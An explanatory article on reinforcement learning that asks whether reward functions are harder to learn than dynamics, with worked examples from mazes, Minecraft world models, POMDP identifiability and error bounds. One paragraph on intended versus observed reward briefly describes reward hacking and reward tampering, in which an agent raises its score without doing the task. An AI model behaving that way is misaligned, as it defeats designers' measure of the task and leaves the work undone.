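# Why reward functions are often harder to learn than dynamics, and what this means for model-based and model-free reinforcement learning

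## What a reinforcement learning agent has to learn

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, sees what happens and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Without being shown the right actions, it has to learn to collect as much reward as possible over time. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, control robots and fine-tune chatbots.

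An agent can learn three separate things about its task: how the world changes, how its sensor readings depend on the state of the world, and what it is rewarded for.

### States, actions and returns

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts:

- a set of states s, the situations the world can be in
- a set of actions a
- a transition model P(s'|s,a), the probability that the next state is s' after action a in state s (the "dynamics")
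- a reward function R(s,a), the rule that assigns a number to each state and action
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent chooses actions using its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action in each state.

The university lecture *Model-Based RL and RL from Human Feedback* (Poupart, 2026) uses a maze whose states are the squares of a grid four columns wide and three rows high. The agent starts at (1,1), and its moves sometimes do not go in the intended direction. Square (4,3) ends the run with a reward of +1, square (4,2) ends it with −1, and every other square gives −0.04. In one recorded run, the agent receives −0.04 seven times before reaching (4,3), for a total of 0.72. In another, it receives −0.04 four times before reaching (4,2), for a total of −1.16.

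That total is the return. In general it is a discounted sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The maze has γ = 1, so all rewards count equally. A smaller γ makes later rewards count for less. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 if it is seventeen steps away. The agent therefore does better to arrive sooner. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

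### Reward and value

The reward function scores a single step, while a value function estimates the total future reward that the agent can expect from a state, V(s), or from an action in a state, Q(s,a). Square (3,3) of the maze has a reward of −0.04, like any other ordinary square, but its value is high because it is next to the good exit. In the first recorded run, the return from that square was 0.96.

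Bellman's equation ties the two together for an agent that acts optimally:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s') ]

The sum runs over all possible next states s', so values depend on both the reward function and the transition model. If moves in the maze ended in the wrong square more often, the values of most squares would fall, but the reward function would not change. Most reinforcement learning algorithms mainly estimate values, which is hard, but it is a different problem from learning the reward function.

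### Hidden states and beliefs

The agent in the maze always sees which square it occupies, but a real robot seldom has such complete information. Its camera might show a door in a building that has forty of them. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, models this case by adding a set of observations o and a sensor model P(o|s), the probability of each observation given the true state. *Monte Carlo Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) defines a POMDP with separate transition, observation and reward functions, and the formalism does not require an agent to learn them in the same way or from the same data.

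Since the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a belief state, a probability for every state the world might be in. After each action and observation it updates the belief b with Bayes' rule:

new b(s') ∝ P(o|s') × Σ P(s'|s,a) b(s)

Here the sum runs over the previous states s, and ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that is standing still and does not know which of two rooms it is in. It starts with a probability of 3/4 for room A. It then takes a picture whose features would appear with probability 3/4 in room A and 1/2 in room B. Multiplying gives 9/16 for A and 1/8 for B, and after rescaling, the belief in room A has risen to 9/11, or about 0.82.

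The update uses the transition model and the sensor model but not the reward function, so a robot can work out where it is without knowing any rewards. It needs the reward function to choose what to do. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) defines the reward at a belief state as the average of the rewards of the possible states, weighted by the belief. Suppose that putting down a parcel is worth 10 in room A and −5 in room B. With a belief of 9/11 in room A, the expected reward for putting it down now is about 7.3. Although the three parts are defined separately, errors in one can affect the others during training. The same paper describes how a wrong transition model distorts the beliefs, which then distort whatever the agent learns about rewards.

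People can also know one part without the other. *RENEW* (2026), which trains transition models on human judgements, gives the example of a simulated run in which the agent teleports through a wall. Someone comparing runs by task performance may prefer this one because it reaches the goal faster, while someone comparing them by realism will reject it because walls are solid.

### Two ways to use the same experience

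Every step an agent takes produces a record (s, a, r, s') of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Model-free and model-based agents use the same records in different ways.

A model-free agent learns a policy or a value function directly and never predicts next states. The classic method is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s,a) for every state and action and corrects it after each step:

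Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a' available in the next state, and α is a learning rate that sets the size of the correction. Consider the move "right" from square (1,3) in Poupart's maze, with invented values. Suppose the move's current estimate is 0.50, the best estimate at the next square, (2,3), is 0.80, and α is 0.1. The agent moves to (2,3) and receives a reward of −0.04. The bracket equals −0.04 + 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.26, so the estimate rises by a tenth of that, to 0.526. The next time, the same move takes the agent to (1,2) instead, where the best estimate is only 0.40. The bracket is now −0.166, and the estimate drops to about 0.509. Over many visits the estimate settles near the average of the two outcomes, although the agent never stores how often each one occurs.

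A model-based agent learns a transition model, or starts with one, and uses it to plan or to train. In the three runs that Poupart records, the agent moves right from (1,3) three times, reaching (2,3) twice and (1,2) once, so it estimates the probabilities as 2/3 and 1/3. It also averages the rewards from those moves and gets −0.04. If the next squares have the values assumed above, the agent can calculate the value of the move in one step as −0.04 + (2/3)(0.80) + (1/3)(0.40), or about 0.63. Q-learning approaches the same figure by small corrections. In larger problems, a neural network replaces the counts.

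Poupart gives greater sample efficiency as the benefit of a model and greater complexity as its drawback. A model also makes it easier to adapt when the reward changes. If the designers raise the penalty for each step from 0.04 to 0.10, the model-based agent can keep what it has learned about movement, change the reward and plan again. The Q-learning agent can't do this, because every value in its table includes the old penalty.

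### How the agent gets its rewards

Reinforcement learning agents are classed as model-based or model-free by whether they use a model of the dynamics. Either kind may know the reward function, be able to query it, or only receive the rewards it outputs.

*Model-based Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as "reversible access" to the dynamics. An agent with a model can query the outcome of any action in any state, repeatedly and in any order. In real experience, it has to continue from wherever its last action left it. The same contrast applies to rewards. An agent with query access can look up the reward of any state, including one it has only imagined, while an agent without it gets only sampled rewards, which are single numbers for things it has actually done, and doesn't see the rule that produces them.

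In Murphy's diagram of an agent in a large world, the agent computes its own reward by comparing its internal state with a goal, but in his formal definition of the MDP, the environment sends the reward as a random draw. The textbook by Gammelli and colleagues also treats the reward in two ways. Its basic planning method fits a transition model to data and then scores each candidate plan with a reward function R, which must have been supplied. Its version of Dyna-Q, which adds simulated steps to ordinary Q-learning, learns to predict both the reward and the next state, though a footnote mentions that an agent may need to learn only one of the two.

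The reward function is sometimes trivial to write. If the task is to reach a goal state, the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. It is much less clear how to write one for "shear the sheep to obtain wool", an instruction for agents in the video game Minecraft. Murphy points out that a single state may not show whether the agent has followed the instruction.

When nobody can write down the reward rule, designers can train a reward model, which is a learned estimate of the reward function. Companies train chatbots this way in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank several responses to the same prompt, a reward model is trained to predict the rankings, and a model-free algorithm then trains the chatbot using the reward model's scores. Reward models are also used in robotics, with or without learned dynamics. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations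 and Preferences* (2019), the robot starts with a model of its dynamics and learns only the reward, first from a person's demonstrations and then from that person's choices between pairs of trajectories. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023), the robot never observes a numerical reward and also has to learn its dynamics, which it uses to generate imagined trajectories for a person to rank.

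Crossing the two questions gives six types of agent.

| | Reward rule known | Reward modelled | Reward only sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dynamics not learned** (given or ignored) | AlphaZero, a board-game program that has the rules of the game | Chatbot training with RLHF | Q-learning |
| **Dynamics learned** | Fit a transition model, then score plans with a given R | Dyna-Q | Hybrid agent |

The hybrid agent in the last cell learns the dynamics but gets its rewards as samples from the real environment. It can predict which state an action leads to but not the reward there, which makes planning awkward.

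### Intended and observed reward

The intended reward, which is what the designers want scored, can differ from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. For example, a delivery robot might earn a point whenever a scanner at the door registers a parcel. The designers want people to get their parcels, but the robot also earns points for parcels left out in the rain, because the scanner registers those too.

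An agent can do well on the observed reward but badly on the intended one. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) describes a robot that maximises its reward function without completing the task, a failure known as reward hacking. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) distinguishes the true reward function, r, from a learned approximation, r̂. Its experiments hide r during learning, then use it to evaluate the resulting policies. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. If an agent can influence that computation, it may increase its observed reward by doing so, which is called reward tampering.

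The distinction gives "learning the reward function" two meanings. A reward model could learn the observed reward by predicting the door scanner's output perfectly, yet contain no information about whether anyone received a dry parcel.

### The claim and its premises

Moerland and colleagues discuss the reward function only briefly. They write that it is technically part of the model but "usually easier to learn" than the transition probabilities, since it adds only one number to the prediction.

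One view is that the reward function is often harder to learn than the transition and sensor models. On this view, those models are comparatively easy to fit because ordinary experience supplies the data, while rewards often depend on latent factors, which affect the reward but do not appear in the agent's observations.

People are the obvious source of such factors. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), the reward function depends on a person's cognitive state. According to the paper, the closest known earlier procedure is a set of simulated experiments on user preferences, which infers this state from the user's history rather than assuming that the system can observe it.

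Murphy calls learning the parameters of a POMDP "very difficult", which casts doubt on the premise that dynamics and sensors are the easy part to learn. He also describes contextual MDPs, in which a hidden parameter changes both the dynamics and the rewards, so latent factors are not unique to rewards. Moerland and colleagues' remark concerns an agent that sees the state and has a reward in every record it learns from, and they may well be right about that agent. The claim that rewards are harder to learn than dynamics is most likely to hold where the reward is missing from the records or depends on something that the recorded state leaves out.

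## Why transition and sensor models can be fitted from data

The view that rewards are the hard part to learn starts from the premise that ordinary experience is enough to learn the transition and sensor models. To train a transition model, an agent predicts what will follow an action and compares the prediction with its next observation. Nobody has to label that observation, so each time step supplies its own training target. Researchers call this self-supervised learning. A camera running at 20 frames a second yields 72,000 targets an hour.

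To fit a transition model with adjustable parameters θ, designers look for the θ that makes the recorded transitions most probable. They maximise the log-likelihood

L(θ) = Σ log P(s'|s,a; θ)

where the sum runs over all the records (s, a, r, s'). The reward r is in the records but not in the formula.

Suppose a robot has pushed a door ten times while it was closed, and the door opened eight times. If p is the probability that a push opens the closed door, the log-likelihood of these results is 8 log p + 2 log(1 − p). This is −6.93 for p = 0.5 and −5.45 for p = 0.9, and it reaches its maximum of −5.00 at p = 0.8. The best estimate is therefore the observed fraction, 8/10, which is why counting was enough in Poupart's maze. Its standard error is about 0.13 after ten pushes and would be about 0.013 after a thousand. If the open door stayed open after 19 of 20 pushes, the estimated probabilities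 for a push on the open door are 0.95 that it stays open and 0.05 that it closes.

Engineers can't count positions and speeds this way, so they fit a function instead. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a fixed spread, maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising the squared difference between the predicted and actual next state. In *Learning Accurate Long-term Dynamics for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Wilcox and colleagues (2020) train some neural networks for robots to minimise the squared error, and others to output a normal distribution and minimise its negative log-likelihood.

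### Calibrating a sensor

A sensor model takes a little more work to fit, because P(o|s) relates readings to the true state and the sensor provides only the readings. Engineers therefore calibrate the sensor by pointing it at something whose true value they already know. Suppose a technician places a rangefinder 2.00 m from a wall and gets readings of 2.03, 2.05, 2.01, 2.04 and 2.02 m. The readings are 3 cm too long on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 cm. After repeating this at a few other distances, the technician has a usable P(o|s). The known distances are labels, but the technician can measure them with a tape in minutes and reuse the fitted model for every later task until the sensor drifts.

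A learner with access to the true states can also fill in the sensor table by counting, as with the door. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) includes such a learner as a baseline in small grid-world puzzles. It estimates P(o|s',a) as the share of visits to s' after action a that produced the observation o, and it estimates the transitions in the same way. Counts give no information about situations the agent has not visited, so larger problems need a model that generalises. The baseline did badly even in these small puzzles. In one where the best possible average reward was 0.865, it scored 0.084 with 10 demonstrations and 0.322 with 1,000.

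### Learning dynamics from video

Dreamer 4 is such a model, and most of what it learns comes from unlabelled video. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft, with their mouse and keyboard actions recorded. One network compresses each frame into a compact code. A second network receives the codes of earlier frames, the actions, and a noisy version of the next frame's code, and learns to restore the clean version. If an action is missing, a standard placeholder replaces it. To generate a new frame, the second network starts from pure noise and cleans it up in four passes.

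The researchers then tested how much action data the model needed. They kept all the video but removed the actions from most of it. Each model was given 320 frames of new video and generated the next 16, which the researchers compared with the real ones using two measures of image similarity, PSNR (pixel errors) and SSIM (local structure). They put the results on a scale from 0%, for a model trained without actions, to 100%, for a model trained with all of them. Ten hours of actions gave 53% on PSNR and 75% on SSIM. A hundred hours, or 4% of the video, gave 85% and 100%. Without actions, a model has to spread its predictions over everything the player might do next. Actions narrow the possibilities, and the model apparently doesn't need many examples to learn how they do this.

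What the model learned about actions also carried over to places that appeared only in its unlabelled video. In another test, its training data included actions only for the Overworld, Minecraft's ordinary landscape of forests and oceans. The lava-filled Nether and the End appeared only in video without actions, yet the model still reached 76% on PSNR and 80% on SSIM there. The video was necessary, since a model trained without video of the Nether predicted it poorly.

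These tests measured prediction. The agent that played the game was trained with the actions for all 2,541 hours, partly because it began by imitating the players. It also needed rewards, so Hafner and colleagues defined 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting an iron pickaxe, and took a success signal for each from event annotations already in the dataset. Successes are rare. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to collect a diamond. The researchers therefore filled half of the training data with sequences in which a player completes a task. They trained the dynamics model only on the other half, because a model trained on so many successes would predict success too often.

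The resulting agent, which practised entirely inside the learned model, found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long games and made an iron pickaxe in 29%. The version trained only to imitate players never found a diamond and made the pickaxe in 17%.

On the project's web page, Hafner and colleagues write that the reward model learned to recognise success even in imagined scenes. So in Minecraft the reward does not look harder to learn than the dynamics, though it helped that success at these tasks is usually visible on the screen and that the game had logged it. Hafner and colleagues varied the hours of actions but not the number of reward labels, so it isn't known whether 4% of the labels would also have been enough.

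*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) compares the two kinds of signal more directly in an experiment on the previous version of Dreamer. The agent learns to represent its surroundings by predicting rewards and values and by reconstructing what it sees. Switching off each of these signals in turn showed that the agent's performance depended mostly on reconstruction, which needs no rewards.

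### Errors that build up

A model that is accurate one step ahead can still be poor fifty steps ahead. In an imagined rollout, each prediction becomes the starting point for the next one, and its error comes along. If f is the learned model, ε₀ the error in the first prediction and ε₁ the error in the second, then the state predicted after two steps is

f( f(s₀,a₀) + ε₀, a₁ ) + ε₁

When a model predicts several steps ahead, the total error depends on whether the dynamics enlarge or shrink the errors from earlier steps. Suppose each step adds 1 cm of error. If the dynamics also enlarge the existing error by 5% per step, the prediction is off by 2.1 m after fifty steps. If they shrink it by 10% per step, as happens when a robot's controller keeps steering it back to its path, the error levels off at about 10 cm.

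Lambert and colleagues avoid the repeated steps with a network that predicts the state h steps ahead directly from the current state, h, and the settings of the controller that will choose the actions. Any point in a recording can serve as the start and any later point as the target, so a run of 100 steps contains 4,950 training pairs. On a simulated cart-pole, a simulated robot arm and a small quadrotor, the network was clearly more accurate than one-step models beyond about 50 steps. However, it can only make predictions for the kind of controller it was trained on, not for arbitrary sequences of actions.

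Dreamer 4 keeps the one-step design and tries to make each step more robust to errors. The network predicts clean frames directly, which Hafner and colleagues found to accumulate fewer errors than predicting the more usual target, the direction from noise to clean data. They also add a little noise to the earlier frames so that the network tolerates small flaws in its own output. The statistical distance between 20-second generated videos and real ones was 57 for the full model, against 124 with the usual target (lower is better). The model still has only 9.6 seconds of memory, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

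Compounding error limits how far ahead an agent can plan, but the agent doesn't lack labels. It can measure each error by comparing its prediction with the real next state, and more experience or a better training target can reduce the error.

### Good predictions from the wrong model

Hidden states pose a more serious problem. When the agent can't see the state, whether that is the inside of a lock or another driver's intention to change lanes, it can only check its predictions of observations:

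L(θ) = Σ log P(next observation | earlier observations and actions; θ)

Two different pairs of transition and sensor models may get the same score. The models are then not identifiable, meaning that no amount of this kind of data would show which pair is correct.

Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026) studied when this happens in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*. Their agent knows the possible actions and observations but not the states. It acts at random and records one long sequence of actions and observations, from which it tries to work out the number of states and the transition and sensor matrices. The researchers built the test problems themselves, so they could compare the agent's estimates with the true values. One problem was Tiger, a classic puzzle in which the agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors. They ran each experiment with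 100 random seeds.

The standard method, expectation-maximisation, estimates which hidden states the agent passed through, refits the matrices to that estimate, and repeats. It consistently settled on models that predicted future observations correctly but had the wrong matrices. This may be a weakness of the method, which often gets stuck at a solution that small changes cannot improve. Shaw and colleagues propose a method that does better. It counts how often each short history precedes each short future and arranges the frequencies in a large matrix, whose rank gives the number of hidden states. Factoring this matrix yields the transition and sensor matrices in unknown coordinates. The method finds the right coordinates by using the fact that each sensor matrix, in the form used here, must be diagonal.

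This method recovers the whole model if every state produces its own pattern of observations under a suitable set of actions. If some states produce the same pattern, it recovers only the transitions between groups of states that share a pattern. The frequency matrix grows exponentially with history length, so the method only works for problems with few states.

Shaw and colleagues prove with a counterexample that no other method could do better from the same data. The example has three positions on a line: left, middle and right. The action "sense" reveals whether the agent is at the left end, "reset" does the same and also moves it there, and "float" moves it at random and reveals nothing. The middle and right positions therefore look identical. The first model below is theirs, and the second comes from applying their change of coordinates and relabelling the positions to match.

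| Float from | Model 1: chance of left, middle, right | Model 2: chance of left, middle, right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.400, 0.500, 0.100 | 0.400, 0.526, 0.074 |
| Middle | 0.500, 0.100, 0.400 | 0.475, 0.126, 0.399 |
| Right | 0, 0.500, 0.500 | 0, 0.526, 0.474 |

Suppose the agent starts at the left end and floats twice. In Model 1, the chance that it is back at the left end is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.41. In Model 2, it is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.526 × 0.475, which is also 0.41. The two models give the same probability for every observation after every sequence of actions, because the change of coordinates cancels out.

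The two models' predictions differ once someone attaches a reward to a hidden state. If being in the middle is worth 10, the expected reward after one float from the left end is 5.0 in Model 1 and 5.26 in Model 2. This gap is small, but more data won't shrink it. If the agent had received that reward while exploring, it would have acted as an extra observation and distinguished the middle from the right. The problem arises for designers who learn the dynamics first and add the reward later, although being able to do this is supposed to be one of the advantages of having a model.

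The planning experiments by Shaw and colleagues fit this account. When the recorded observations included the rewards, a planner did about equally well with the true model, the recovered model, and a purely predictive model with no explicit states. After training, the researchers added a new goal of reaching the middle of a hallway, where the observations are ambiguous. In one version, the middle had a recognisable signature, and rewarding that signature was enough. In a noisier version, being in the middle produced the same mixture of observations as being completely unsure of one's location, so a planner with rewards on observations made unnecessary resets. A planner with the reward on the hidden state itself behaved correctly, but only after there was enough data to bring the estimated transition matrices close to the true ones.

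### What a language model's prior adds

If several models fit the data equally well, prior knowledge can still favour one of them. Pinductor, a system by Six and colleagues, gets that knowledge from a large language model. It gives the language model a description of the task, a template that names the parts of the state, and typically ten recorded episodes. The language model writes short programs for the starting state, the transitions, the observations and the rewards. Pinductor tests these programs by moving a set of possible hidden states forward with the transition program and comparing the predicted observations with the real ones. It then returns the score and the worst mismatches to the language model, which revises its code. Pinductor never uses the true hidden states.

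Unlike Pinductor, an earlier system called POMDP Coder is given the hidden states during training, yet Pinductor did about as well in most of the grid puzzles. In Lava, where the agent has to find a gap in a wall of lava, the average rewards were 0.594 for Pinductor and 0.599 for POMDP Coder. The language model's first attempt won only 8% of Lava games, compared with 83% after revision, so it did not just recall the answer. It did rely on the description, though, and its average reward in Lava was zero without one.

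A prior can't supply evidence that is missing from the recorded data. In Block, a gripper stacks blocks in three columns, and in the 780 recorded steps it never pushes against the end of the row. The data therefore fit the true rule, that the gripper stops at the edge, and a wrong rule, that it reappears at the other end, equally well. After fitting to the recorded data, eight of ten runs had a fully correct model, perhaps only because stopping is the more natural guess, and two had the wrong rule. Later practice introduced the wrong rule into three more runs, and only one of those recovered. Games played with a correct model scored 0.257 on average, and games played with the wrong rule scored exactly zero.

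In Block, the reward and sensor programs were correct in every game, so the transition model was the weak point, even though reward functions are often harder to learn than dynamics. The task description specified the target arrangement, but neither it nor the recordings covered the effects of the agent's actions, which the agent had to work out.

Lava produced a different kind of error. In the real game, the agent can step into lava, which ends the game with no reward. Half of the runs ended with a model in which lava instead blocked movement like a wall. These runs earned 0.457 on average, not far below the 0.514 of the correct ones, because entering lava never helps under either rule and the best route is the same. The program had put a fact about rewards, that entering lava earns nothing, into the dynamics. This would matter if the designers changed the reward, for example by rewarding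 the agent for entering lava.

Six and colleagues also gave the language model only actions and observations, without names, descriptions or rewards. In most runs of a puzzle with a locked door, it identified the symbols for the key, the locked door and the open door. It never identified lava as a hazard. The key's role can be inferred from how the world changes, but lava's harm appears only in the reward and the end of the game, which the researchers had withheld.

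### Is a policy easier to learn than a model?

Some researchers think that learning a model is the wrong goal, and that finding a good policy for a task is often easier than fitting a general model of the dynamics. *A Model, You Know What I Mean?* (Recht, 2018) describes this view. For example, a thermostat rule such as "Turn the heating on below 20 °C" works without any model of how heat moves through the house. Even a correct model doesn't guarantee success. Six and colleagues gave their planner the exact rules of Minesweeper, and it won only 3% of games on a 6 × 6 board with about 1.9 million possible arrangements of mines.

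Recht replies that in continuous control, which covers machines such as cars and drones, "we always have models". Engineers take the form of the equations from physics and fit the unknown numbers, and even a rough fit is often good enough for planning. Recht calls building a self-driving car by trial and error "ludicrous".

To illustrate, Recht uses a simplified quadrotor whose state s is its position and velocity. At each step the position changes by the velocity, and the velocity changes by the control input a, with a little noise. The model-based method assumes only that the dynamics are linear, s' = As + Ba. It applies random inputs for ten steps and picks the matrices A and B that minimise

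Σ ‖s' − As − Ba‖²

Those ten samples gave the matrices correct to three digits, and planning with them gave a nearly optimal controller. Three model-free methods had to find only the two settings of a simple controller. The best of ten attempts with each method performed about as well after about 500 trials of ten steps each. The typical attempt with policy gradient, a standard model-free method, needed about 4,000 trials, and some attempts were still unstable after 5,000.

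The test favors model fitting because the real system is linear, nearly noiseless and fully observed, and the fitted model has exactly the right form. Recht also suspects a bug in the policy-gradient code and concedes that nobody knows how inaccurate a model can be before control suffers. Even so, a gap of several hundred to one on such a small problem is hard to attribute to tuning. Recht's case for fitting a model is strong when engineers broadly understand a machine's physics, but weaker when states are hidden and in games like Minesweeper, where planning is the main difficulty.

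Recht's planner was given its cost function, the squared distance from the target plus the squared control input, and did not have to learn it. If the cost had instead been the annoyance of people living under the flight path, the planner could have used the same ten samples to estimate A and B just as well, but the samples would have contained no information about the cost.

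## Which is harder when rewards are fully observed

Rewards should be easiest to learn when the agent sees the whole state and every record includes a reward. Suppose such a task has 1,000 states and 10 actions. The reward function then consists of 10,000 numbers, one for each state-action pair. The transition model needs about 10 million, because each pair has a probability for each of the 1,000 possible next states. One visit to a pair is enough to learn its reward if the reward isn't random, but the visit shows only one of the possible next states.

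This count exaggerates the difference, because in most tasks an action can lead to only a few next states. A robot can't teleport across a building, as Dann and Brunskill point out in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2015). If each state-action pair has four possible next states and the agent knows which four, the transition model has three free numbers per pair, because the four probabilities must add up to 1. The total is 30,000, only three times as many as the reward function has.

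Planning also doesn't require every probability to be accurate. The agent needs the average value of the next states, and errors in the individual probabilities partly cancel out in that average. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an optimal bound on the experience needed to find a near-optimal policy. This bound grows with the number of state-action pairs (10,000 here), not with the number of transition probabilities.

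An agent that knows the rewards still needs samples to learn the transitions. Suppose policy A has a 50% chance of reaching a reward of 1.0, and policy B has a 60% chance of reaching a reward of 0.9. Policy B is better, with an expected reward of 0.54 against 0.50, but an agent that knew only the two rewards would choose policy A. *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses an example of this kind to prove that solving the task can take more samples than learning the rewards.

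### Why researchers often assume a known reward

Many researchers assume that the agent already knows the reward function. Dann and Brunskill do so in their study of how many episodes an agent needs before it acts well. The agent might be tutoring software, for example, and each episode a year of preparing a new student for the same exam. They explain in a footnote that learning the transitions usually takes more data than learning the rewards, and add that their result extends readily to unknown rewards.

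Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, still give their agent the reward function. On four control problems, such as swinging up a pendulum, the agent learns its own representation of the state, the dynamics and the sensor model from scratch. Knowing the reward function doesn't tell it where the rewarded observations occur, so its planner favours actions that should teach it something about its model. In its tenth episode, the agent kept the pendulum upright for 75% of the steps. Without this preference for informative actions, it failed to reach the goal in its tenth episode on three of the four problems, although an agent acting at random did reach it.

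An agent can also use one set of transition data for many reward functions. If it explores before it knows which of M reward functions will apply, the experience it needs grows only as a power of log M, according to the bounds in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*.

### What each kind of error costs

An analysis that assumes a known reward can't show how much damage a wrong reward model does. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, fill this gap for agents that practise inside a learned model, as Dreamer 4 does. They compare the return J that a policy earns in the real environment with the return Ĵ that it appears to earn in the learned one, and prove that

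|J − Ĵ| ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + γ L_r (1 + L_π) ε_dyn / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γ L_f (1 + L_π)) ]

Here ε_rew is the reward model's largest error on any state and action, and ε_dyn is the dynamics model's largest one-step error. If the state changes by one unit, the policy's action changes by at most L_π. If the combined input of state and action changes by one unit, the next state changes by at most L_f and the reward by at most L_r. The proof assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that γ L_f (1 + L_π) is below 1.

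Suppose γ = 0.9, L_f = 0.5, L_π = 0.5 and L_r = 1. The reward model adds an error of at most ε_rew at every step, and the discounted sum 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … is 10, so the reward term is 10 ε_rew.

Errors in the dynamics model build up from step to step. If the imagined state is off by one unit, the policy's action is off by up to 0.5, so the input to the dynamics is off by up to 1.5 and the next state by up to 0.75. Each step also adds a new error of up to ε_dyn. The worst-case state error therefore levels off at ε_dyn / (1 − 0.75) = 4 ε_dyn, which can change the reward by up to 6 ε_dyn. Summing the discounted reward errors gives a dynamics term of about 41.5 ε_dyn. If both one-step errors are 0.01, errors in the dynamics model can distort the return by up to about 0.42, and errors in the reward model can distort it by up to 0.10.

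The coefficients depend heavily on the task. If the reward changes slowly across states, with L_r = 0.1, the dynamics coefficient drops to about 4.2, and an error of a given size does more harm in the reward model than in the dynamics model. If L_f increases from 0.5 to 0.7, the dynamics coefficient rises to about 245, and at 0.75 the bound no longer applies. The bound also doesn't apply to a reward that jumps from 0 to 1 when a block touches a bin, because that reward has no finite L_r.

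*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives a similar split for plans of a fixed length. The dynamics term can grow with the square of the number of steps, while the reward model's own error grows linearly.

These are worst cases. The bound from Timor and colleagues shows how errors can spread, but it predicts their size poorly. They checked it on 525 combinations of a task, a policy and a flawed model, and it held every time. The median ratio of the bound to the real gap was about 29 for the 375 combinations that used standard control tasks with linear dynamics, and about 286 for the 150 that used synthetic tasks.

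### How quickly the errors shrink

Timor and colleagues also measured how fast each model improves with data. They built an artificial environment out of two neural networks with fixed random weights. Both networks receive a state of 12 numbers and an action of 4 numbers. One of them outputs the next state, and the other outputs the reward. The researchers then trained two new networks to imitate them, using between 2,000 and 200,000 samples, and repeated this 100 times at each of seven sample sizes. On 5,000 held-out transitions, the average squared errors followed these curves:

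- dynamics error ≈ 0.34 × N^(−0.11)
- reward error ≈ 90.4 × N^(−0.96)

where N is the number of samples. Between 2,000 and 200,000 samples, the fitted dynamics error falls from 0.147 to 0.089, while the reward error falls from 0.061 to 0.0007. Halving the reward error takes about twice as much data. Halving the dynamics error takes more than 500 times as much.

The factors 0.34 and 90.4 can't be compared because the errors have different units. The dynamics error adds up squared errors in 12 state coordinates, while the reward error is in squared units of reward. Multiplying all rewards by 10 would make the reward error 100 times as large without making the reward any harder to learn. The exponents don't depend on the units, and the reward exponent is about nine times as large as the dynamics exponent.

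Timor and colleagues attribute this to the size of the targets. The reward network has to fit one number, while a dynamics network with the same number of hidden units has to fit twelve. The design of the experiment probably contributed as well. The true dynamics end in a tanh function, which keeps every coordinate between −1 and 1. The dynamics network has no final tanh, so it can't reproduce them exactly, whereas the reward network has the same form as the true reward function.

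The gap disappears on simpler tasks. In 30 control tasks with linear dynamics, the exponents ranged from 0.97 to 1.05 for the dynamics and from 0.99 to 1.08 for the reward. The factor of nine therefore applies only to one environment and one pair of networks. Still, neither set of tasks provides evidence that the reward is harder to learn.

In all these tasks, the reward depends only on the state and action that the learner sees. The reward network receives all 16 numbers that determine the reward, and every sample is labeled with the correct value. The results therefore support Moerland and colleagues' remark that rewards are usually easier to learn than dynamics, but only under the conditions where it was already most plausible.

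### Splitting a budget between transitions and rewards

Reward labels sometimes cost extra, for example when an expert has to score a robot's movements. Designers then have to decide how many transitions and how many labels to buy. Timor and colleagues derive the ratio that minimises their bound:

N_dyn / N_rew = (α / β) × [ γ L_r (1 + L_π) / (1 − γ L_f (1 + L_π)) ] × (c_rew / c_dyn) × (ε_dyn / ε_rew)

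Here α and β are the exponents for the dynamics and the reward, c_dyn and c_rew are the costs per sample, and the errors are those at the best split of the budget. When labels cost more, the best split has more transitions per label, although labels can still take up a larger share of the budget. When the planning horizon is shorter, the best split has fewer transitions per label, because errors in the dynamics have less time to build up.

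A rough example uses the constants from the worked bound and takes the errors from the two fitted curves. If a transition and a reward label each cost 1 and the budget is 100,000, the best split is about 85,000 transitions and 15,000 labels. If a label costs 10, the best split is about 60,000 transitions and 4,000 labels, so labels take up 40% of the budget even though the reward is much easier to learn here.

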